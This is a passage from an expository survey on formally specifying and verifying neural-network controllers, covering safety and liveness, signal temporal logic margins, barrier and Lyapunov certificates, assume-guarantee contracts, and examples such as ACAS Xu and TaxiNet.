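| CORA | 28 | 4 | 18 |

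Three of these verifiers had solved every instance of the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, but only α,β-CROWN solved every instance here. If the instances compare pairs of full ACAS Xu networks, it handled 600 ReLUs in each instance.

Verifiers can check some comparisons on larger networks. A benchmark of networks for computer systems, with 33,000 to 37 million weights, includes monotonicity requirements for networks that estimate how many database records match a query. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in the benchmark, but Ladner and colleagues do not report how many concern monotonicity and how many only limit the prediction error.

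## Safety and liveness over time

A network that drives a car produces thousands of outputs in one journey, and each output affects the inputs that follow. Requirements on such a closed loop therefore concern whole journeys. A closed loop's trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the system and its surroundings pass through in one run. In the emergency braking system, a state could be the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and the current brake command. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever if a run ends. A trace property is still a set of acceptable traces.

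### Bad things that never happen and good things that eventually do

Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define both in terms of prefixes, which are the finite beginnings of traces:

- In a safety property, every trace that violates the property has a prefix that no continuation can repair.
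- In a liveness property, every prefix, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

Staying more than 5 metres from an obstacle is a safety property, because once the distance has dropped to 4.9 metres, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Reaching the destination is a liveness property, because a car that hasn't arrived after an hour might still arrive. It remains a liveness property even if the car has run out of fuel, because the definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including sequences the car could never produce.

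*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) notes that a finite prefix is always enough to expose a violation of a safety property, but never enough to expose a violation of a liveness property. A tester who watches the car for a week without seeing it arrive has therefore not found a counterexample, because the car could still arrive later.

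Many requirements are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. For example, "Keep more than 5 metres away until you reach the destination, and do reach it" combines the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea is elementary. For any property P, a prefix is called hopeless if none of its continuations satisfies P.

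- The safety part contains every trace without a hopeless prefix. It is a safety property because a trace outside it has a hopeless prefix, and so does every continuation of that prefix.
- The liveness part contains every trace that satisfies P, plus every trace that has a hopeless prefix. It is a liveness property because any continuation of a hopeless prefix belongs to it, and every other prefix has a continuation that satisfies P.

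A trace in both parts has no hopeless prefix, so it must satisfy P to be in the liveness part. Conversely, every trace that satisfies P is in both parts. The theorem does not cover hyperproperties such as monotonicity, which no single trace can violate.

### "Eventually" and "within ten seconds"

The requirement that a car eventually brakes after an obstacle appears is a liveness property. If the car must brake within ten seconds, the requirement behaves like a safety property, because a recording of ten seconds without braking after the obstacle appears proves a violation.

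The second classification depends on an assumption about time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that responses with a deadline have many characteristics of safety, and explained this by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without this condition, a trace could have states at 5, 7.5, 8.75 seconds and so on, with each step half as long as the one before. The trace would be infinite but never reach ten seconds. If the car never brakes, the trace violates the requirement, yet after every prefix there is still time to brake. A controller that runs at a fixed rate, such as ten times a second, cannot produce such a trace.

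Deadlines also make some questions easier to answer by computer. Ouaknine and Worrell's *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* describes a language that can express both permanent conditions and responses within a time limit. It proves that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula in this language is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true.

Someone has to choose the time limit, but for physical machines a deadline is usually a better requirement than "eventually", which a brake can satisfy by engaging an hour late.

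### Temporal logic and the margin of a trace

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for program verification in 1977, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Gφ means that φ is true now and at every later step, Fφ that it is true now or at some later step, and Xφ that it is true at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually becomes true and φ stays true until it does. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) express the goals of three standard control exercises in this logic. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car up a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up. The first is a safety property and the other two are liveness properties.

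The braking rule has the same form as the first:

G [moving ⇒ distance > Δ]

Linear temporal logic uses only whether "moving" and "distance > Δ" are true at each step. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, uses the underlying numbers. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), it differs from linear temporal logic in describing continuous signals and allowing explicit time limits. For example, F over the interval [0, 10], applied to braking, means that braking occurs within ten seconds.

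Signal temporal logic also has a quantitative semantics, a set of rules that give a trace a number as well as a verdict. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, is one of the original papers on it. The literature calls the number "robustness", but "margin" avoids confusion with the robustness of a network. The rules, which *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies to electricity grids, build the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts:

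| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| distance > Δ | distance − Δ |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G φ over an interval | the smallest margin of φ in the interval |
| F φ over an interval | the largest margin of φ in the interval |

A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Suppose Δ is 5 metres and a car is 12, 8 and 5.5 metres from the obstacle at three successive moments. The distances exceed the limit by 7, 3 and 0.5 metres, so the margin of "always more than 5 metres away" is the smallest of these, 0.5 metres. If every measured distance is wrong by less than half a metre, the true distances still satisfy the formula.

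The condition "moving" can also affect the margin. "Moving ⇒ distance > Δ" means "not moving, or distance > Δ", and the margin of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' margins. If "moving" means that the speed is above zero, the margin of "not moving" is minus the speed. At 10, 6 and 2 metres per second, these margins are −10, −6 and −2, so the larger margin at each moment is still 7, 3 or 0.5 and the result doesn't change. If the car then creeps to 4 metres from the obstacle at 0.2 metres per second, the margin is −0.2, although the car is a full metre too close. In kilometres per hour, the same speed is 0.72 and the margin is −0.72. The sign is reliable, but when a formula mixes quantities, the size of the margin depends on the units, so an engineer has to scale the quantities before comparing margins.

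Margins also reflect the difference between safety and liveness. As a run continues, the margin of a G formula never rises, because it is a minimum over more and more moments, and the margin of an F formula never falls, because it is a maximum. The margin on a prefix is therefore an upper bound on the full run's margin for a G formula and a lower bound for an F formula. Boker and colleagues extend the definitions of safety and liveness to properties that give each trace a value instead of true or false.

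### Proving that a learned controller is safe

To prove anything about a closed loop, a verifier needs a model of how the surroundings respond as well as the network. Take a system whose state is a single number x, and a network that decides how much to add to it:

next x = x + u, where u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

The network always returns −x/2, so each step halves x. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and the safety property is that |x| never exceeds 2.

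Reachability analysis computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the system can reach after that step. The true range of x shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and then [−0.25, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic adds the first step's range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], to the range of x and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After the second step it gets [−2.25, 2.25], and the proof fails. These ranges are too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that u always pushes x towards zero, and in a closed loop such errors accumulate from step to step. Better methods track relations between quantities. The verifier CORA uses zonotopes, a type of symmetric many-sided shape that can represent linear relations. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers describe closed-loop uses such as controlling a car that must keep a safe distance over some period.

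Bounded unrolling turns the problem into an ordinary network query. It joins k copies of the network and of the model end to end, and the verifier searches for a starting state that leads to a violation within k steps. A counterexample is a complete error trace. For a controller with 300 ReLUs, a ten-step query contains at least 3,000 ReLUs, and a proof covers only those ten steps.

An invariant covers all steps at once. It is a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no bad state, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. If a run starts in the set, it is still there after one step, hence after two, and so on forever. In the example, [−1, 1] is an invariant, and a verifier has to prove only one implication about a single step:

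for all x: |x| ≤ 1 ⇒ |next x| ≤ 1

Finding an invariant is usually harder than checking it, because the safe states themselves may not form one. A car 5.1 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second satisfies the braking rule at that moment, but will violate it almost immediately. The invariant has to take speed into account. Engineers often define it through a barrier function, which is at least zero in every starting state, negative in every bad state, and never passes from the first range into the second. For a car that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second and a stationary obstacle, one choice is

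B = distance − speed²/16 − 5

where speed²/16 is the stopping distance. At 40 metres and 20 metres per second, B is 40 − 25 − 5 = 10. During full braking, the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. If the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero, B never becomes negative, and a moving car always stays more than 5 metres away. What remains to prove about the network is that it does brake fully in those states, with some allowance for its reaction time. On ice the stopping distance is speed²/4, so the proof holds only under an assumption about the road.

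For complicated systems, developers can train a second network to serve as the barrier function. Training does not guarantee a valid barrier, but a verifier can check whether the result is one. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, contains problems of this kind. Each file combines the trained barrier, the controller, the system's dynamics and its constraints in one network with two to six inputs. The verifier must prove over the whole bounded state space that the barrier excludes all unsafe states and that the system cannot leave the region the barrier marks as safe.

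Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, solved all 12 instances in the benchmark, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark's proposers supply a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, so the even split would fit fine-tuning having repaired every certificate, but Ladner and colleagues do not break the results down this way. The minimal verifier SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but produced no proofs. The networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 weights, so these results show that the method works for small controllers but not how far it scales.

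### Proving that something good happens

A car that never moves always satisfies the braking rule, so a proof of safety does not show that the car will arrive. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness use a different kind of argument, called well-foundedness. The engineer finds a quantity that measures how far the system is from its goal, and shows that this quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

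A ranking function is the simplest case. It gives each state a non-negative whole number that drops by at least one at every step until the system reaches the goal. A run that starts in a state with the number 50 must reach the goal within 50 steps.

A real-valued quantity that falls at every step is not enough to prove that a run reaches its target. In the example where each step halves x, V(x) = |x| falls whenever x is not zero, but a run that starts at 1 never reaches exactly 0. It does eventually satisfy |x| ≤ 0.01. While |x| > 0.01, each step lowers V by more than 0.005, so the run needs fewer than 200 steps. It actually takes seven, but the crude bound is enough to prove liveness and also gives a deadline.

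Control engineers usually want a system to settle near a target state, and they use a Lyapunov function to show that it does. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step away from the target. For a system that halves |x| at each step, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. If the system is continuous and its runs stay in a bounded region, a continuous Lyapunov function guarantees that every run in the region approaches the target. It also provides invariants, because if V starts below some level c, it stays below c.

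A verifier cannot refute a liveness property from a finite prefix of a run alone. If the controller and its environment are deterministic and receive no outside input, the verifier can refute the property by finding a loop, because a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal will repeat the same states forever. Real-valued states rarely repeat exactly, so this works best for systems with a limited number of states.

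The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies Lyapunov functions to a learned controller for a quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) restricted to two dimensions. The α,β-CROWN team trained the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. Each of the 80 specifications covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any specification, even though the network has only 275 weights and six inputs.

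The proofs apply to a simplified quadrotor whose equations of motion are replaced by a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This avoids trigonometric functions, which many verifiers handle badly. A guarantee for the original equations would also need a bound on the approximation error, small enough that V still decreases under the largest error the bound allows.

### Learning from temporal formulas

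Temporal formulas can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most reward. Designers often struggle to express what they want as a reward. They can instead write a temporal formula and have the agent maximise the probability of satisfying it. If they can compute how each action changes the trace, they can also train the agent to increase the margin of signal temporal logic. *STLCG++* (2025) makes this margin differentiable, so that gradient descent can increase it.

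Yang and colleagues studied which formulas an agent can reliably learn to satisfy, using a standard guarantee called "probably approximately correct". The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best achievable. The guarantee must hold in every environment, and the number of trials may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that this is possible only for finitary formulas, which can always be determined to be true or false within a fixed number of steps.

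Their argument uses two environments in which an agent in state g has two buttons. In the first environment, each press of the left button moves the agent to the goal h with probability p, and each press of the right button moves it with probability p to a trap q, from which it can never reach h. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the buttons' effects. Always pressing the correct button satisfies the formula F h with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent can keep pressing forever, while always pressing the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0.

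Until the agent has seen a press lead somewhere, its experience is equally likely in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. In at least one of them, the guess will be wrong at least half the time. The chance that N presses all do nothing is at least (1 − p)^N. The probability of failure can therefore be at most δ in both environments only if ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which means

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

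For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of presses is enough for every environment.

The same environments are counterexamples for the safety formula "never enter q". The limit therefore applies to both safety and liveness formulas, including the braking rule, because G covers an unlimited future. It does not apply to "reach h within 100 steps". If p is one in a million, even the best policy reaches h in that time with a probability of only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most that much. With no time limit, a wrong guess removes all chance of success.

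Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms in the two-button environment, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell, so someone who doesn't know p cannot tell when to stop training.

They discuss several ways around the result. The most direct is to use a bounded horizon, such as "stay more than 5 metres away for the next 100 steps". Linear temporal logic needs a conjunction of 100 terms to express this, but other languages have shorter notation. Bounding the horizon loses little for a car journey, since the journey has a limited length.

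Another is to assume a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition in the environment. If none has a probability below 0.001, for example, p cannot be arbitrarily small and the argument fails. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm with a guarantee under this type of assumption. The guarantee depends on the assumption being true, and engineers know the probabilities of rare events least well. An algorithm can also report the smallest ε it has established, but this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

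Discounting changes the objective by giving less weight to later events. Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted versions of temporal formulas are learnable at any fixed discount setting. However, the best policy for the discounted objective may not be the best for the original formula. Suppose one route reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it in 50 steps. Under the formula F goal, the second route is better because it always reaches the goal. With a discount of 1% per step, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 and the second 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the agent learns to take the riskier first route. A discount closer to zero would reverse the preference, but how close it must be depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

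The theorem limits what an agent can guarantee from its own trials. It does not prevent developers from training on the braking rule and then proving that the finished controller satisfies it, because a verifier uses a model of the car and the road rather than samples of their behaviour.

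## Assumptions about the environment and the link to the whole system

The barrier-function proof for the braking car holds only if the road is dry. This is an environment assumption, a condition on the world outside the network that the guarantee depends on.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

To keep track of such conditions, engineers split a system into parts and write a contract for each: if assumption A holds, the part guarantees G. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains the part M and satisfies A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule for combining such claims is

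from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

where M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two parts running together, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. Suppose M₁ is an aircraft with its steering controller, M₂ is a camera with a network that estimates the aircraft's position, and A limits the error of the estimate to one metre. An engineer proves that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whenever A holds, and separately that the camera and network satisfy A. Retraining the network then affects only the second proof.

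If M₂ includes the weather, nobody can prove the second claim outright, so the final guarantee still depends on some assumption. That assumption also needs checking because a contract is an implication, so if the assumption A is impossible, every system satisfies the contract.

Environment assumptions differ in what would show them to be false:

- **Bounds on disturbances and sensor error**, such as "the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres". The proof covers the worst combination within the bounds, however unlikely, and one measurement outside them refutes the assumption.
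- **Models of other agents**, such as "the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed". Pilots can react to what the system does, so these are harder to justify than a bound on a sensor.
- **Input distributions.** Many theoretical guarantees in machine learning assume that a network meets only inputs drawn from the distribution it was trained on, and Seshia and colleagues count this as a specification in its own right. A single strange input doesn't refute it, because rare inputs are still possible.
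- **Declared operating conditions**, such as a range of speeds for which the designer intends the system. An operator can often enforce these by refusing to use the system outside them.

### Writing a distribution as a program

A distribution over road scenes is hard to write as a formula. Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues published in 2019, lets engineers write it as a short program. The following illustration describes scenes for the emergency brake:

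```
v = Range(5, 20)
gap = Range(10, 40)
ego = new Car with speed v
lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap
param weather = Discrete({'clear': 0.8, 'rain': 0.2})
require gap > v * v / 16 + 5
```

Each run of the program draws one scene. "Range" picks a number uniformly, "ego" is the car under test, and rain has a probability of 20%. The last line discards scenes in which even full braking on a dry road would come too late. This changes the distribution of speeds and gaps, and therefore what the program assumes about traffic, even if an engineer adds the line only for convenience. At speeds below about 9 metres per second it discards nothing, but close to 20 it discards two thirds of the gaps, so the fastest speeds end up a third as likely as the slow ones.

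A simulator then plays each scene forward, and the share of runs that satisfy a requirement gives a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it, at a chosen level of confidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines such tests with contracts. Its braking system measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The paper assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because the median of three numbers never lies outside the range of any two of them.

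Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes. Those needed no testing, so all the tests were run on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the proved lower bound on the probability of keeping a safe distance was 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a single block, both at 99.8% confidence. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bounds were 99.81% and 99.61% respectively, at 99.9% confidence.

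These numbers depend on assumptions that the simulations did not test. The sensors are simple models that add errors to the true distance. Vin and colleagues also assume that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. Their rule adds up the failure probabilities of the parts, so the total cannot be raised above 99% by testing the other parts more. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that anyone combining such results must also keep track of the assumptions behind them. For example, a 99% result measured in dry weather and another measured in mixed weather cannot be combined into a guarantee for either condition.

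Writing the proofs may become the easy part. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, whereas the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs from either source, but it cannot check whether a laser works as its manufacturer says.

### Three steps from the weights to the road

A contract for a network has a further complication. Engineers state it in the problem space, in quantities such as metres, but the network receives normalised numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe the deployed component as u ∘ f ∘ e. The function e (the embedding) turns physical quantities into network inputs, f is the network, and u turns its outputs back into physical quantities. They divide the proof into three steps:

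1. for all h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(system(h))
2. for all g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
3. Ξ(f)

Ψ is the system property, such as "the car stays on the road". Φ, the solution property, is what the rest of the system needs from any component h that does the network's job. Ξ, the network property, restates Φ for the network's inputs and outputs. Only the third step involves the trained weights.

Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, suit the first step. They work poorly for the third, because the largest networks anyone has verified entirely inside one have a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers handle far larger networks but cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code, so neither kind of tool suits the second step. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the embedding gap.

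### The car in the crosswind

Their example is a car driving along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The road extends 3 metres to either side of its centre line. At each step, the wind speed shifts by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The network f receives the current reading s and the previous reading s′, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The solution property is

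|s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25

Where this expression comes from becomes clear when we work out the next position. Let p be the current position and p′ the previous one. In the last step the car moved by p − p′, which was its velocity plus the wind. In the next step, the network adds f(s, s′) to the velocity and the wind shifts by some amount d, so

next position = p + (p − p′) + f(s, s′) + d = 2p − p′ + f(s, s′) + d

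The network doesn't know p and p′, only the readings s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, where e and e′ now stand for the sensor errors. Substituting p = s − e and p′ = s′ − e′ gives

next position = [f(s, s′) + 2s − s′] − 2e + e′ + d

The bracketed expression is the quantity in the solution property, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road.

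The argument also requires both readings to be within 3.25, and they are if the car was on the road at the last two steps, since 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. So if the car is on the road now and was one step ago, it will be on the road at the next step, which makes being on the road at two consecutive steps an invariant. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, the first gust moves it by at most 1 metre, and the proof covers every later step. The proof itself establishes the limit on the readings, so the limit is not an additional assumption about the world.

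That completes the first step, which Daggitt and colleagues carried out in the proof assistant Agda. For the second, the software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. In terms of the network's inputs x₀ and x₁ and its output y, the property becomes

0.09375 ≤ x₀, x₁ ≤ 0.90625 ⇒ 2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

Few people would recognise this query as a statement about a road. If a programmer later changed the conversion to (x + 5)/10 and left the query alone, a verifier could still prove it, but 0.90625 would stand for 4.06 metres and the proof would establish nothing useful about the car. The specification language Vehicle prevents such mismatches by generating the query from the specification written in metres. The verifier Marabou then handled the third step, for a three-layer network.

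Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario. It has no obstacles and no destination, and the model checks the car's position only once per step.

### Doubling the sensor error

Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres instead of 0.25. The network's property is still true because the network has not changed, but the bound on the next position is now 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.75 metres, which is off the road. Readings can also reach 3.5, and the property doesn't limit the network's output for readings beyond 3.25.

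A failed proof does not by itself mean that the car is unsafe, so it is worth looking for an actual failure. Take a network that computes f(s, s′) = s′ − 2s + 1.2. The bracket is always 1.2, so this network satisfies the property. One possible run, starting at rest on the centre line, is:

| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Change in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
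| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.7 | | | |

The car leaves the road at the third step. A network that computes f(s, s′) = s′ − 2s would be safe, because its bracket is zero and the car stays within 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 metres of the centre. Both networks satisfy the original property, so it can no longer distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

A stricter property fixes this problem. If the sensor error is at most ε, the bracket must stay below 2 − 3ε. For ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 instead of 1.25 and must hold for readings up to 3.5, so the developer would have to verify the network again and perhaps retrain it. At ε = 2/3, the limit reaches zero and no network can satisfy the property, so this method of proof would require a more accurate sensor.

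### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

In the car example, the network property was derived from the system property. The ACAS Xu properties, most of which the 2017 study proved, were not derived this way, because they constrain only individual pieces of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other.

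The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each new advisory exactly and immediately. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation. The method starts from collisions and works backwards, second by second, to find the earlier states that could have led to them. To keep the number of states finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

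The search covered about 1.27 million groups of collision states and usually found a path within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

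A third case involves the embedding. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just as the direction to the intruder passed from −π to π. In the problem space, both angles mean straight behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. For aircraft that start at different altitudes, Bak and Tran's simulations produced roughly one collision in 20 million encounters.

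Bak and Tran also looked for safe operating conditions. For own-aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the version with rounding has no collisions, by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision. The proof covers positions only at one-second intervals, and two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

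These networks are an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about ACAS Xu in actual use. They do show that networks can satisfy properties written by people who knew the application well and still leave the system unsafe, even in an idealised world.

### Deriving the assumption from the requirement

Finding the car's solution property took some insight, but Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such conditions automatically for TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

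Their method replaces the camera and the network with estimates that can take any value. It then finds every sequence of estimates that would make the controller steer the aircraft into a violation, and removes those sequences. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption. A camera and network keep this aircraft safe if and only if they satisfy it, so a stricter assumption would reject some safe networks.

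In the simplest version, position and heading each have three possible values: left, middle or right. If the aircraft is on the right and heading further right, the controller must turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates of position and heading make it do so. One of these places the aircraft in the middle, which is wrong but harmless. Ordinary training would penalise that mistake as much as a dangerous one.

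The resulting assumption is small enough for people to read. It has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds. But the method cannot prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, because nobody has an exact model of the images the camera might capture.

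### Checking assumptions while the system runs

If an assumption cannot be proved, a monitor can check for violations during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their assumption into a monitor that reads the network's estimates and aborts when the sequence of estimates no longer guarantees safety. They checked the system together with the monitor in PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in probabilistic models, and found no violations of the safety requirements.

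The drawback is that the monitor interrupts the aircraft. The calculated probability of an abort, based on the network's error rates on 11,108 images, approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. After an abort, an aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for a person, which it could not do in the air.

The monitor's guarantee also depends on the model's assumption that each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The monitor does not receive the aircraft's true position, but under this assumption the starting position and the commands determine it. If a gust or a slippery surface moves the real aircraft differently, the guarantee no longer applies.

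The car in the crosswind shows how much a monitor can miss. Write s⁺ for the next reading and e⁺ for its error. The equation for the next position then gives

s⁺ − 2s + s′ − f(s, s′) = d + e⁺ − 2e + e′

The car's computer can calculate the left-hand side. If the assumptions hold, the right-hand side is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in size, so a larger value proves that the wind or the sensor error has exceeded its bound. In the run in the table, the left-hand side is −1.5 at the second step, which raises no alarm. At the third step it is 2.5 if that reading is exact, which would raise the alarm, but the car is already off the road. A constant sensor error cancels out, since e − 2e + e = 0, so a sensor mounted 2 metres too far to the left would never trigger this monitor.

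### Can anyone list what the world might do?

A common objection is that any list of environmental conditions leaves something out, such as an overturned lorry or a plastic bag on the lens, and the proof does not cover those cases. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation.

An assumption can limit a disturbance without listing its possible causes. The car's proof allows any sideways push that changes by at most 1 per step, whether it comes from wind, a sloping road or something no engineer thought of. This works well when the causes act through a few physical quantities, but much less well for a camera, because fog and low sun can't be measured in the same unit.

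For cameras, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do list conditions, but they avoid having to list every sequence of them. They measured TaxiNet separately on bright and dark images and found that it estimated the heading correctly 91% of the time in bright light and 54% in the dark. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of a violation over two periods of 20 steps each was:

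| Lighting | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last figure comes from a single model built from all the images, and it is ten times too pessimistic for a sunny day and much too optimistic for a night. Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for lighting that changes unpredictably. Suppose some condition on the aircraft's likely position holds before and after each period, and the probability of a violation in any one period is at most ε, whatever the lighting. Then the probability of a violation over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 3%, the bound for ten periods is 26%. It covers only the lighting and weather that somebody has listed and photographed, so snow would need its own data.

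Another approach is to measure how well the assumptions hold in a new environment before relying on them there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) record how often a vision network makes errors of each size in each situation, and put a confidence interval around each frequency. They then prove a minimum probability of safety that holds for all frequencies inside the intervals. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals. The result is a guarantee with two probabilities, such as "with 90% confidence, the system is safe in this environment at least 95% of the time".

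In two small case studies, the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. It produces a separate confidence for each situation, and these are hard to combine. Taking the lowest would be cautious, but a situation with few data points can lower it, so Peper and colleagues recommend the median. However, the median can hide a bad fit in almost half of the situations, which may be the dangerous ones.

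The objection is correct that none of these replies gives a guarantee for an environment nobody has described. It applies equally to testing, which relies on the usually unwritten assumption that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. A written bound of 0.25 metres at least gives an engineer something to measure when a new sensor is introduced.

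## Languages for writing specifications, and errors in using them

A verifier can check a bound only if it is written in a language the verifier accepts. For most verifiers, that language is VNN-LIB, which the annual verification competition has used since 2021. A VNN-LIB file is little more than a list of inequalities between individual numbers. CAISAR and Vehicle are higher-level languages that look more like ordinary mathematics, and their compilers translate specifications into input for the verifiers.

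### VNN-LIB 1.0

Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the property y ≤ 1.5. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the assertions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 1.5))
```

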